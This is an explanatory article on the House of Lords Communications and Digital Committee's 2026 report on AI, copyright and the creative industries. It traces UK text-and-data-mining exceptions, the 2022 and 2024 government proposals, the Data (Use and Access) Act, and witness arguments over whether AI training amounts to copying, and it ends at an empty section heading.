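# The House of Lords committee report on AI, copyright and the creative industries

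## What a Lords committee report is, and where AI training meets copyright

*AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) is a report on how United Kingdom law should treat the use of books, music, journalism, pictures and other creative work in building artificial intelligence. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, thirteen members of the upper house of Parliament chaired by Baroness Keeley, published it on 6 March 2026. It is about generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code at a user's request. Developers build these systems by copying very large amounts of existing material and analysing it for statistical patterns, and copyright protects much of it.

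The committee did not think the law out of date. In its view the trouble lies in widespread use of works without permission, and in how little AI companies disclose about what they have used, which leaves owners unable to enforce rights they already have. It wanted a "licensing-first" system, in which developers need permission, normally paid for, before they use protected works. Its six main recommendations to the government were:

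- Rule out a copyright exception that would let companies copy works for commercial AI training unless the owner has opted out.
- Protect creators and performers against unauthorised digital replicas (realistic computer-made imitations of a person's voice or appearance) and against harmful AI output "in the style of" their work.
- Put AI developers under a legal duty to disclose what they trained their models on.
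- Create the conditions for a licensing market that is fair to rightsholders and developers of different sizes.
- Back open technical standards for controlling the use of works, recording where content came from and labelling AI output.
- Give priority to "sovereign" AI models, that is, models developed and governed in the UK.

On the first of these, the committee asked ministers to publish a final decision on AI and copyright within a year, and to state clearly in the meantime that they would not introduce the opt-out exception.

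### The standing of the report

The government is free to reject all six. A select committee is a group of members to whom the House gives a subject and certain powers, which do not include changing the law. House of Commons committees mostly shadow a single government department, while Lords committees cover broad subjects, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. This one considers "the media, digital and the creative industries". That remit suited a dispute in which the technology industry and the creative industries turn to different departments, and the committee questioned both Secretaries of State.

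In a standard inquiry, according to UK Parliament's *Lords select committees*, the committee chooses a subject, invites written evidence, questions witnesses in public, and then meets in private to agree a report. For this report, the committee held seven sessions with 21 witnesses and received 29 written submissions. It also approached some experts directly, including Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel, to whom it sent a list of specific questions. One was whether a trained AI model can be said to store copies of the works it learned from. According to Brunel University of London's *Written Evidence*, the committee cited her answers twenty times.

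Witnesses normally attend by choice. The committee can "send for persons, papers and records", but UK Parliament's *Select committees*, a chapter of the Lords' procedural handbook, treats a formal summons as a last resort, and the power does not extend to people outside UK jurisdiction. According to the handbook, a report contains the text agreed by a majority of the committee, based on the chair's draft. Members who disagree can propose amendments and have the votes recorded, but they cannot issue a minority report.

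The government has undertaken to reply in writing to a committee's report within two months of publication "if possible", and the House lists overdue replies every Monday. A debate in the House may follow, usually after the reply has arrived. In a written answer of 9 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026), Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, counted 29 committee reports since September 2024 that had not received a reply in the recommended time. The reply to the copyright report was also slightly late. It appeared on 15 May 2026, ten weeks after the report, according to Parliament's record of the inquiry, *AI and copyright* (2025).

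### What copyright covers

The main UK copyright statute is the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, or CDPA. It gives copyright to original literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, to sound recordings, films and broadcasts, and to the typographical layout of published editions. A work is original if it comes from its author's own creative choices and not from copying someone else. Protection usually lasts until 70 years after the end of the year in which the author dies, so nearly everything on a present-day news site is still within its term.

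Copyright arises automatically, without an application. This is convenient for authors but makes it hard for others to know what they may copy. A company that gathers millions of web pages, for example, has no register to check them against. Alina Trapova, a lecturer in law at University College London, told the committee in a session published as *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) that she might believe her own drawings were protected but a judge might decide otherwise.

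The author is normally the first owner of copyright in a work, but if an employee makes the work as part of the job, the employer owns the copyright unless they have agreed otherwise. A newspaper therefore owns the copyright in what its staff reporters write, while a freelancer initially owns the copyright in her article. "Rightsholder" covers both, as well as publishers and record labels that have acquired rights from the people who made the work, so a payment to a rightsholder does not necessarily go to a creator.

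Section 16 of the CDPA gives the owner the exclusive right to do certain restricted acts "in the United Kingdom", including copying the work, issuing copies to the public, performing it, adapting it and communicating it to the public electronically. Anyone who does one of these without a licence infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The territorial limit matters because developers often train their models in countries with more permissive law, as the government acknowledged in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* of 18 March 2026.

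Section 17 defines copying broadly, as reproducing a work in any material form. This includes storing the work electronically and making copies that are transient or incidental to some other use, so a file held briefly on a server can legally be a copy.

Infringement still requires taking the whole work or a "substantial part" of it. Section 16 sets no word count or percentage, so what counts as substantial depends on the work and the part taken. Copyright also protects only the way an author has expressed something, so anyone may use the facts in an article, the idea behind a novel or a painter's general style.

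### The two exceptions that matter for AI

Most of the British argument has been about text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns, trends and other useful information. TDM typically requires copying the material. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee described the development of generative AI as a use of TDM techniques. Paragraph 16 of its report identifies two existing copyright exceptions that might be relevant.

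Section 28A of the CDPA, which dates from 2003, concerns temporary copies. It is the provision that a person would look to for the copy of a page that a web browser holds while displaying it. To qualify, a copy must meet all of these conditions:

- It is temporary, and either transient or incidental.
- It forms an integral and essential part of a technological process.
- Its sole purpose is to enable either a lawful use of the work or an intermediary's transmission of the work between other people over a network.
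- It has no independent economic significance.

The exception does not cover computer programs or databases. This gap matters to AI developers because models that write software are trained on software.

Section 29A of the CDPA is the only exception aimed expressly at TDM. It allows a person who already has lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis solely for non-commercial research. The copy must carry a sufficient acknowledgement, unless this is impossible for practical or other reasons. The researcher may not pass the copy to anyone else, or use it for any other purpose, without the copyright owner's permission. If someone sells the copy or hires it out, the law treats it as an infringing copy. A contract term that forbids such copying is unenforceable.

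A linguist whose university subscribes to a newspaper archive could therefore copy the archive to study how reporters' vocabulary has changed, even if the subscription terms prohibited mining, but she could not give her copies to a company building a chatbot. The line between research and commerce is less clear when universities and companies work together, and Eleonora Rosati, a professor of intellectual property law at Stockholm University, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that section 29A "remains untested".

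The UK has no broad exception for commercial TDM, unlike the European Union, Japan and Singapore.

### One article, four stages

Copying can occur at several points in the life of an AI system. In paragraph 17 of its report, the committee adopted a four-stage account from the evidence of Bosher and of Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex. To illustrate the stages, suppose a staff reporter on a regional newspaper writes 800 words about a flood, giving the height of the river, the number of houses under water and a description of the high street at dawn. The newspaper owns the copyright in the wording, but nobody owns facts such as the height of the river.

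#### Collection and cleaning

A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, finds the article on the newspaper's site. A scraper then extracts the text and saves it in the developer's database. The developer might also get the article through a subscription news service, in a dataset assembled by a third party, or from the newspaper itself under a licence.

The developer then prepares the article for use. Software removes unwanted material from the page, deletes duplicates and divides the text into tokens, short fragments that the system handles as numbers. These steps typically create several copies of the article, some very short-lived, and the last may look nothing like what the reporter wrote. Guadamuz has argued that extensive cleaning makes a claim over any individual work more difficult, because the work is no longer recognisable in its original format. But this does not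 rule out a claim over the earlier copies. The version the scraper saved had the reporter's sentences in order, and storing a work electronically is copying under section 17.

The legal question is whether a licence or an exception covers all this copying. The source also matters, because material taken from behind a paywall or from a pirate site is in a different legal position from material lawfully obtained. Rosati described how a dataset can be "like a Russian doll", appearing lawful from outside but containing material scraped from websites without the owners' consent. In the American case *Bartz v Anthropic*, the AI company Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over books it had obtained from pirate collections known as shadow libraries.

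#### Training

The developer now runs the prepared text through the model repeatedly. A language model typically learns by predicting the next token in a passage, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve those predictions. The flood article shifts the weights very slightly, as does every other text, and the government's March report put the number of inputs for the most advanced models in the billions. Some developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular task. That set could well include a newspaper archive.

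The trained model is a collection of numbers, not a library of readable articles. Even so, a model that was supposed to learn only general patterns sometimes retains a specific item from its training data and can reproduce it, which is called memorisation. This might happen with the flood article if, for example, many other sites had republished it and some of the duplicates remained after cleaning.

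Training raises two legal issues. The first is that training requires copies of the article on the developer's machines, and it is disputed whether those copies need the newspaper's permission when they are brief, tokenised or later deleted. No UK court has ruled on whether unlicensed training infringes copyright. The second is memorisation, because a model that has retained the article is more likely to reproduce a substantial part of it for a user later.

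#### Use of the finished model

Computer scientists call this stage inference. A user asks a chatbot what happened in the flood, the system turns the question into numbers, and the model generates an answer. If the model relies only on its weights, it does not access the article again.

Many services also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches outside material when the user asks a question and uses it to compose the answer. It may search the web, find the newspaper's page, copy the text and supply it to the model with the user's question. This is how a chatbot can discuss a flood that happened after its training ended. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted that several Google products, including Gemini and the AI Overviews in its search engine, work this way.

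With RAG, copying continues after training ends. The system may copy or temporarily store the newspaper's article each time a user asks about the flood, and each copy raises the question of permission again. A licence that covered only training would not answer that question. Proof would not be simple either, because the inner workings of models are hard to interpret, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether a sentence in the answer came from the retrieved page or from patterns learned in training.

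#### Output

The chatbot's answer might give the height of the river and the number of flooded houses in new words. The newspaper has no copyright in those facts. If the answer instead repeats the reporter's description of the high street, whether the model memorised it or retrieved the page, it may reproduce a substantial part of the article. It may also communicate that part to the public, which is a separate restricted act. A lawyer can compare the answer with the article, as in a traditional copyright case, without knowing how the model works.

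A user could also ask for an account of another flood in this reporter's style. The result might sound enough like the reporter that a regular reader would guess the name, and be good enough that nobody commissions the reporter to write about that flood. It will not usually infringe copyright if it reproduces none of the reporter's protected wording.

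## From the first proposed exception to the Data (Use and Access) Act, 2021 to 2025

Since 2021 the UK government has twice proposed letting companies mine copyright works for commercial purposes without permission, and both times it backed away after protests from the creative industries. The first proposal, made before most people had heard of generative AI, went further than the second because it gave rightsholders no way to opt out.

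### The proposal of 2022

The Intellectual Property Office, the government body responsible for copyright and patents, opened a consultation on AI on 29 October 2021. It offered five options on text and data mining: leave the law alone (option 0), improve licensing (option 1), extend the existing exception to commercial research (option 2), or allow mining for any purpose, either with an opt-out for rightsholders (option 3) or without one (option 4). Ministers chose option 4 in the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, published in June 2022.

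The consultation produced little evidence on text and data mining. It drew 88 written submissions, but only 65 respondents expressed a preference on mining, and they supplied almost no figures. Rightsholders said that nobody had shown a problem, and some said they had never refused a mining licence. Users said that licences cost too much, or became unworkable when a project needed works from many different owners. The two sides had some room for agreement. Certain rightsholders could have accepted a limited exception that still let them license commercial uses, and some users thought an opt-out might be appropriate if software could read it.

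The government preferred option 4 to that middle ground, judging it "the most supportive of AI and wider innovation". Ministers feared that investors would take AI projects to the EU, Japan or Singapore, where exceptions were broader. The UK had limited its exception to non-commercial research in 2014 because EU rules then required it to, and Brexit had removed that constraint.

Under the plan, rightsholders would have lost the power to charge for mining licences in the UK and could not have excluded mining by contract. Their main safeguard was that a company would need lawful access to a work before copying it. A newspaper with a paywall could still have charged an AI developer for a subscription, although not for the mining itself, but one that published free on the open web would have received nothing. The safeguard would also have given little protection to an illustrator who has to show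 her pictures publicly to attract commissions.

The music industry body UK Music called the exception "music laundering". The Lords Communications and Digital Committee discussed it in *At risk: our creative future* (HL Paper 125), a January 2023 report on the creative industries as a whole. The committee called the proposals "misguided" and said the government should pause them immediately, as Complete Music Update's *UK creative industries welcome new report from House Of Lords committee* (2023) reported. The committee was concerned that international businesses could scrape other people's content and profit from it without paying. It also said the proposals took "insufficient account of the potential harm to the creative industries", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and the creative industries* (2023).

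About two weeks later, on 1 February 2023, the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that the government would not proceed with the proposed exception, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He could not yet call this formal policy because other departments still had to agree. He conceded that officials should have found out how strong the opposition was before they announced anything, and concluded that governments should try not to legislate "in periods of political turmoil".

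Freeman did defend the reasoning behind the plan, saying that Britain had not been going out "on a massive limb" because the EU, the United States, Japan and Singapore all allowed more mining than the UK. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP who had briefly been technology minister in 2022, replied that none of them had an exception as wide as the one proposed. He thought Singapore came closest, but said it was not a net exporter of music and did not have a creative economy on Britain's scale.

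Freeman also described a problem that dropping the exception would not solve. Researchers in the life sciences and social sciences had told the Intellectual Property Office that they could negotiate with an obvious owner, such as a university, but often could not find out whom to ask about online material. He thought the Office had been asking the right questions, and he promised further consultation.

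### The failed code of practice

The government next proposed a voluntary code of practice agreed between AI developers and creative businesses, which some respondents to the 2021 consultation had suggested. The Intellectual Property Office set up a working group to agree the code, aiming for summer 2023.

Baroness Stowell of Beeston, then chair of the Lords committee, opened a debate on *At risk* on 7 July 2023, recorded in Hansard as *Creative Industries (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2023). She said the abandoned proposals had thrown creative businesses "under the bus, and needlessly so", since many companies combined technology and creativity profitably without undermining intellectual property. She looked forward to the Office's plans and said the committee would watch them closely. The minister replying to the debate said the Office aimed to publish a draft, based on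 principles, before Parliament's summer recess.

No code appeared that summer. In February 2024, the government confirmed in its response to a consultation on AI regulation that it had shelved the plan. The law firm Pinsent Masons attributes the failure to a breakdown in talks. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells licences to copy published material, called the outcome disappointing in a statement.

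The two sides had disagreed about the law as well as the wording of a code. Rightsholders believed that training on their works without permission was unlawful, while developers denied this and argued that their systems "would simply collapse" without a legal exemption, according to *Model behaviour* (2024), an article on Technology's Legal Edge, the law firm DLA Piper's technology blog. A developer who thinks the law already allows training, or who can train in another country, has little reason to volunteer payment, and a publisher who considers that training infringement has little reason to sign a code that tolerates it. A code could have helped with practical matters such as identifying crawlers, but it could not settle who needed a licence.

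### How the committee's view hardened

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its second report on the subject, *Large language models and generative AI* (HL Paper 54), on 2 February 2024, a few days before the government gave up on the code. The report dealt with the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee was optimistic about the technology, which it thought could bring huge economic rewards. It had "even deeper concerns" about the government's commitment to fair play on copyright than about the power of a few large companies over the market.

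Some technology firms, the committee wrote, were using copyright material without permission and "reaping vast financial rewards". It accepted that the legal position was complex, but it thought the principles were clear: copyright exists to reward creators, to stop others using their work without permission and to encourage innovation. The law was failing to secure those results, and the government could not "sit on its hands for the next decade" in the hope that the courts would provide an answer. The committee wanted ministers to do three things:

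- Settle the dispute definitively, with new legislation if necessary.
- Give rightsholders a way to check whether developers had used their work without permission.
- Invest in large, high-quality datasets, so that developers would have licensed material to train on.

In chapter 8 of the report, on copyright, the committee also considered requiring developers to keep records that rightsholders could inspect, and restricting the use of products built on infringement, particularly in the public sector, as Technology's Legal Edge describes. The committee was disappointed that ministers would not say how they understood the law.

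In its formal response on 2 May 2024, the government restated the basic rule on copying and said that its application to AI models was in dispute, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*. The government declined to comment further while cases were before the courts.

Baroness Stowell wrote to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, the same day. She called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", and compared the roughly £400 million it had committed to a new AI Safety Institute with its failed round tables on copyright. She also rejected the argument about court cases, writing that ministers would not breach the convention against commenting on live litigation by announcing that they intended to resolve the uncertainty. She had a point, since a plan to change the law is not a comment on what the current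 law means. She concluded that the government's inaction amounted to endorsing what technology firms were doing.

Donelan replied on 16 May, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry page, *Large language models*. Labour won the general election that July. The House did not debate HL Paper 54 until 21 November (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024), when the report was more than nine months old and a different government had to answer for the policy.

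The committee examined AI and copyright in two further reports in the new Parliament, *The future of news* (HL Paper 39, paragraphs 105 to 128) and *AI and creative technology scaleups: less talk, more action* (HL Paper 71, paragraphs 172 to 179). The second was an inquiry into growing technology companies, so the committee heard the views of business as well as those of publishers and artists.

From its January 2023 report to its March 2026 report, the committee held that the UK can have a strong AI sector without letting companies take creative work for nothing. None of the thirteen members listed in HL Paper 54 was still on the committee in 2026, so this view did not depend on a particular chair or group of peers.

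The committee's recommendations became firmer over time. In 2023 it asked ministers to pause an exception that had no opt-out, and was willing to see whether a voluntary code would work. In 2024 it wanted legislation if necessary. By 2026 it wanted a statutory duty of disclosure and opposed an exception even with an opt-out. In HL Paper 54 the committee had blamed a legal framework that was not achieving its purpose, but in the 2026 report it described the framework as sound and blamed unlicensed use and secrecy. This change weakens the case for a new exception, because a government that accepts the later view has no reason to rewrite the rules on what developers may copy.

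### The four options of December 2024

The new government set out its plan in the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024), a consultation that ran for ten weeks from 17 December 2024. Ministers said the status quo "cannot continue". Creators were struggling to control or charge for the use of their work, and uncertainty about the law was discouraging AI companies from training models in the UK. Developers that trained abroad did not have to respect UK rights, which put smaller British firms that could not afford to train abroad at a disadvantage.

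The government wanted to give rightsholders control over their work and the chance of payment, give developers access to large amounts of online material, and ensure transparency about what developers used. It tested four options against these three objectives.

**Option 0** was to do nothing. Owners would still find it hard to enforce their rights, and developers would still face legal risk, which the government expected to fall most heavily on small firms and new entrants.

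**Option 1** was to require a licence in every case. A company offering an AI service in the UK could not avoid the requirement by training its model in another country. The government accepted that this would give creators a clear route to payment, but expected developers to invest elsewhere and feared that some of the most capable models would not be available to British users. If developers did not operate in the UK, creators might not receive the extra licensing income.

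**Option 2** was a broad exception for mining, including commercial AI training, with few or no restrictions. On his blog TechnoLlama, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz wrote that it was "pretty much the same" as the 2022 proposal (*UK government publishes consultation on copyright and AI*). The Intellectual Property Office now thought such an exception was highly likely to constrain the growth of the creative industries and might conflict with the UK's obligations under international law.

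Option 3, the government's preferred option, was an exception with an opt-out. It would have allowed developers to train on any work to which they had lawful access, including anything on the open web, unless the owner had reserved the rights, normally in machine-readable form. The government promised not to introduce the exception without measures to make developers disclose their sources and to make reserving rights easy.

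If the regional newspaper puts its reporter's article about the flood on its website with no reservation, a developer could train on it without a licence under option 2 or option 3. If the newspaper adds a valid reservation, the developer would need a licence under option 3 but not under option 2. Under option 1, the developer would need a licence either way. Under option 0, the newspaper and the developer would still disagree about whether the developer needs one.

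Ministers presented option 3 as a balance between the two industries, and it was a concession compared with the 2022 plan. The previous government had consulted on the same basic idea in 2021 but chose something wider. For rightsholders, though, the important comparison was with existing law, which does not treat silence as permission. Option 3 would have reversed that default and left it to owners to object. Some of them had made this complaint about the opt-out in 2021, as the UK Government recorded at the time.

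Both sides used other countries' laws in their arguments. The table lists the four options alongside the rules that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee compared in its 2026 report.

| Option or law | May a company copy works for commercial AI training without a licence? | What can an owner do about it? |
|---|---|---|
| UK option 0: no change | In dispute; no exception expressly allows it | Sue, with an uncertain result |
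| UK option 1: licences in all cases | No, even if it trains abroad and offers the service in the UK | Refuse, or charge for a licence |
| UK option 2: broad exception | Yes, with few or no restrictions | Very little |
| UK option 3: exception with opt-out | Yes, if it has lawful access and the owner has not reserved the rights | Reserve the rights, then refuse or charge |
| EU: Directive 2019/790, Article 3 | No; the article covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Not applicable to commercial training |
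| EU: Directive 2019/790, Article 4 | Yes, if it has lawful access and the owner has not reserved the rights | Reserve the rights, then refuse or charge |
| Japan: Copyright Act, Article 30-4 | Yes, particularly for "non-enjoyment purposes" | No general opt-out |
| Singapore: Copyright Act 2021, section 244 | Yes, for computational data analysis | No general opt-out |
| United States: Copyright Act 1976, section 107 | Sometimes; courts decide case by case whether the use is fair | Sue, and argue that the use is not fair |

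Japan's phrase refers to uses in which nobody is reading, watching or listening to the work for its own sake, such as using a computer to count word patterns in a novel. American fair use, by contrast, is a general defence that does not mention mining. A court weighs the purpose of the use, including whether it transforms the original; the nature of the work; how much of it the defendant took; and the effect on the market for it. The Intellectual Property Office pointed out that owners may be able to control and license their work under such a system, but may need expensive litigation to establish that they can.

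Option 3 was closely modelled on Article 4 of the EU directive. The government called the EU's experience a useful precedent but admitted that nobody was sure how well the opt-out worked or how much licensing it had produced. Option 1 had no equivalent among these laws, so its supporters were asking the UK to be stricter than its main competitors. However, they believed the CDPA already required a licence for training in the UK, so for them the new element was the rule for models trained abroad.

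### The contest over the Data (Use and Access) Bill

Before the consultation ended, opponents of option 3 tried to amend a government bill on the use of data, which had been introduced in October 2024 and was going through the House of Lords. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without party allegiance, proposed amendments that the House debated on 28 January 2025. The amendments would have reinforced the application of existing copyright law to AI models and required developers to disclose more about the works they had trained on.

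Disclosure mattered for licensing as well as enforcement. A newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its archive is in a weak position to ask for a fee, because the developer can decline to say whether it used the archive.

Two days later peers debated option 3. According to Hansard's *Creative Industries* (2025), one speaker asked what assessment ministers had made of its effect on creators, and concluded the answer was "little or none". This was a little unfair, because the government had published a summary assessment of the options alongside the consultation, though it had not carried out a full economic assessment before naming a preferred option.

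The Commons removed the amendments that the Lords had added to the Bill. Sir Chris Bryant, a minister in both the culture and technology departments, explained the government's position to MPs on 11 March. He said that he wanted "genuine transparency" about training data and accepted the intention behind the amendment, but that a bill about data was not "the right vehicle".

A bill becomes law only when both Houses agree on the same text, and peers used this rule to keep the issue under debate. In May they proposed new wording. One version, Amendment 49B, would have required AI companies to publish detailed business data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Bill requiring inquiry into use of copyright works*. Peers voted for a disclosure duty several times in May and early June, but the Commons, where the government had a large majority, rejected it each time.

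The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report quotes open letters that both sides published on 12 May. More than 400 people and organisations from the creative industries told the Prime Minister that the amendments would let developers and creators build licensing arrangements that could sustain human-made work. Elton John and Paul McCartney were also calling for tougher legislation. AI company founders, investors and some academics argued that the amendments would badly damage Britain's chances of leading in AI. They wanted ministers to work out a solution through the consultation instead.

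The government and Baroness Kidron were closer on disclosure than the repeated votes suggest. Ministers had called transparency "a prerequisite" for option 3, but they disagreed with her about timing. She wanted developers to disclose their training data under existing law, which would have helped owners enforce the rights they already had. The government wanted to address disclosure in a package that might also include the new exception. If the amendments had passed, the creative industries would have gained disclosure without conceding anything, and ministers would have had less to offer them in exchange for accepting an opt-out.

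The Lords gave way on 11 June 2025, and the Bill received Royal Assent on 19 June, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Act*. The compromise is in three sections of the Act:

- Section 135 requires the government to publish an assessment of the economic impact of each of the four options, including the effect on copyright owners, AI developers and users.
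- Section 136 requires a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI. It must make proposals on technical standards, developers' access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement.
- Section 137 requires a statement of progress within six months of the Act.

Northridge Law's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that ministers had nine months to produce the assessment and the report. They published both in March 2026. The Act put duties only on the government, not on AI companies as the amendments would have done, so it did not require developers to disclose anything. Peers did win a deadline and some influence over the contents. The report had to consider AI systems developed outside the UK and enforcement by a regulator. The economic assessment had to look separately at individuals and small businesses, many of whom would find it hardest to monitor the use of their work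 or to pay for licences.

The government dropped its support for option 3 soon after the Bill became law. By September 2025 the culture secretary had described a "reset" and told MPs that the government no longer had a preferred option. She and the technology secretary had held round tables with both industries over the summer, and in November and December officials held four expert working groups on technical standards, transparency, licensing and wider support for creators.

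### What the consultation responses can show

On 15 December 2025 the government published the results of its consultation in the statement that section 137 required. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reported a little over 11,500 responses, 10,112 through an online survey and the rest by email.

| Preferred option | Share of online responses |
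|---|---|
| Option 1: licences in all cases | 88% |
| Option 0: no change | 7% |
| Option 3: exception with opt-out | 3% |
| Option 2: broad exception | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

About 80 officials read the responses. The government had promised that a person would analyse every one without the help of AI. (Freeman had suggested in 2023, half seriously, that "smart intelligence systems" might be good at sorting consultation replies.)

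Respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not measure public opinion. Creators had a strong reason to respond, and organisations urged them to. Rightsholders ran what the National Law Review calls "a well-coordinated campaign", and more than 3,000 responses used template letters or survey answers that interested groups had circulated. The government put the result down partly to the large number of replies from individual creators and the creative industries.

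The templates alone do not explain the size of the majority. Even if all of them came through the online survey and supported option 1, removing 3,000 of them would still leave about 5,900 of the remaining 7,100 respondents, or 83%, in favour of licences in all cases. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how the people who did not respond would have answered. A few large AI developers might also train most of the models in use, yet each counts as one response, the same as a single photographer. Collecting more replies from the same groups would not correct for this.

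Most respondents from the creative industries strongly opposed option 3 and wanted licences in all cases, while most of those from the technology sector, including AI developers, favoured option 3 or option 2. The creative industries also strongly supported a legal duty of disclosure. Technology companies had mixed views on disclosure, and many preferred light regulation or measures outside legislation. Several respondents suggested narrower exceptions for activities such as research.

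The results show that option 3 had failed as a compromise. The government had designed it to give each industry part of what it wanted, but the industry whose consent the government most needed had rejected it. Keeping the existing law, which ministers had said could not continue, had more than twice as many supporters among respondents as option 3. But ministers could not learn from a count of preferences whether developers would leave the UK if they had to buy licences, or how much creators would lose if developers did not have to buy them.

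## The inquiry of 2025–26 and the question of whether training is copying

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee launched its inquiry in November 2025, when ministers had abandoned their preferred option but had not chosen another. It wanted to contribute while the government was still working out its policy, so it kept the programme "deliberately concise", with seven public sessions and a targeted call for written evidence. The committee wrote in paragraph 3 of its report that it had not expected to find straightforward solutions in the time available.

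### Who gave evidence

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee first questioned rightsholders' representatives. On 4 November it heard from the heads of the Association of Photographers, the Society of Authors, UK Music and the News Media Association, which represents about 900 newspaper titles. Three weeks later, Eleonora Rosati and Alina Trapova discussed foreign law. On 2 December the committee heard from the Copyright Licensing Agency, the Design and Artists Copyright Society, and Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that license their training data.

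On 9 December, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard from the technology trade bodies techUK, the Startup Coalition and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In a second panel that afternoon, it heard from a professor of computer vision and the technology companies Cloudflare and ProRata.ai. Google appeared at the sixth session alongside the AI company Charismatic.ai, and the two Secretaries of State appeared last, each with an official.

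Google was the only large AI developer to give evidence in person. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft submitted written evidence. The list of witnesses does not include Anthropic, or Getty Images and Stability AI, the two sides in the main British court case on AI training. All the creative industries' oral witnesses came from representative bodies, although the Association of Photographers quoted several of its members. The list does not show whether anyone declined an invitation.

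Organisations representing rightsholders supplied six of the 21 oral witnesses and 11 of the 29 submissions. The large AI developers and the technology trade bodies supplied four witnesses and six submissions. techUK later complained of the committee's "hesitancy to consider international examples". This is a fair description of the session on 9 December, when witnesses turned to American fair use and Baroness Keeley interrupted several times to tell them that it was not the UK's framework. It is less fair to the inquiry as a whole, since the committee had spent an entire session on foreign law two weeks earlier.

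### The case that the law is already clear

Paragraphs 18 to 39 of the report cover the legal dispute, which is mostly about how developers gather material and train models on it. The government had said in 2024 that the law on this was uncertain, but every creative industry witness disagreed. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, a group of more than 70 rightsholders, AI businesses and creative organisations, called UK law "absolutely clear" in its *written evidence (AIC0001)*. The Independent Society of Musicians thought that the law's scope was adequate and that the problem was enforcing it against AI companies.

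They reason that a developer has to copy works to train on them, and that copying is a restricted act, so the developer needs a licence unless an exception applies. Hayleigh Bosher told the committee that reproduction is "a broad legal concept" that covers direct and indirect copies, temporary or permanent, in any form.

Bosher said that the exception in section 29A does not cover a company building a commercial model, because it applies only to non-commercial research. She did not think that large-scale training met the conditions of section 28A, on temporary copies, either. Brunel University of London notes that the committee drew heavily on her reasoning. The technology companies did not argue in any detail that either exception covered them, so the committee had little opposing argument to consider on this point.

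Andres Guadamuz reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. He wrote that building a training dataset will "in almost every case" involve making a copy at some point, so unauthorised copying for training is "capable of constituting infringement". Rosati told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that most countries have no exception for these activities, and that developers in those countries should seek licences by default.

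The scholars disagreed when Lord Knight of Weymouth asked whether AI made it necessary to update UK copyright law. Trapova said it did. She preferred legislation to waiting for the courts, because litigation is expensive for everyone and leaves the rules uncertain while technology changes. Rosati saw no need for an update on text and data mining, and wanted evidence that the existing framework had failed before anyone replaced it.

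### The case that training is learning

Technology witnesses argued that training is not the kind of copying that copyright exists to control. Matthew Sinclair of the CCIA told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that people learn from published material and charge for the work they then do, but owe nothing for what they have read unless they reproduce it. He thought the same should apply to AI, and that developers should pay when a model's output copies a work or when they want a distinctive dataset that is not publicly available.

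Viscount Colville of Culross, who works in television, asked Sinclair whether developers made copies when they built their databases. Sinclair accepted that they did. He called this "non-expressive copying" and said it was the reason a text and data mining exception "is understood to be needed".

That answer greatly weakens the comparison with human learning. A student who photocopies a whole textbook needs a licence or an exception for the copy, however much she learns from it. Sinclair's own account of training includes copying works as well as learning from them. Lord Knight added that human learning is often not free, since someone has usually paid for the book, the newspaper or the television licence. Sinclair replied that an exception could be limited to material the developer had accessed lawfully, which would preserve any subscription fee but would not create a fee for training.

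The US Copyright Office had already rejected the analogy in a report of May 2025, saying that it "rests on a faulty premise". The Office argued that people keep only imperfect, filtered impressions of what they read, whereas a developer makes perfect copies, analyses them almost instantly, and produces a model that can create competing works at "superhuman speed and scale". Its view of American law does not bind British courts, but its description of the process applies equally in the UK.

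Guadamuz saw the "intuitive appeal" of the comparison, since nobody accuses a novelist of infringement for having read other novels. But he thought the industrial scale of training made it different from human reading, and that lawyers should apply established copyright doctrine instead of a metaphor "never designed to bear legal weight". Bosher went further and called words such as "reading" and "learning" misleading rhetoric that AI companies use deliberately.

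Meta argued instead that training extracts "non-expressive data and grammatical patterns" rather than the author's expression. This distinction could matter under American fair use or Japan's exception for "non-enjoyment purposes", but the CDPA has no such general defence, and it treats a stored file as a copy even if no one reads it. Meta's argument therefore supports enacting an exception more than it shows that one already exists.

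Developers also said that no single work matters much. Google wrote that a model depends on the "total collection of works" and does not need any particular one. Meta said that no individual work had a "material influence", and Sinclair put the value of one item among billions at "in effect, zero". Even if they are right, this does not answer the claim of infringement, because a developer who scrapes the newspaper's flood article copies the whole article. The size of the article's contribution to the finished model is relevant to what a licence should cost.

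Roxanne Carter, who leads Google's policy work on intellectual property, argued that generative AI is designed to "produce wholly new content" and is not an information retrieval system. The committee replied that Google itself uses retrieval. Her argument would be a defence to a complaint about output, but a developer can infringe by copying a work for training even if the model never reproduces it.

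### Whether to widen the research exception

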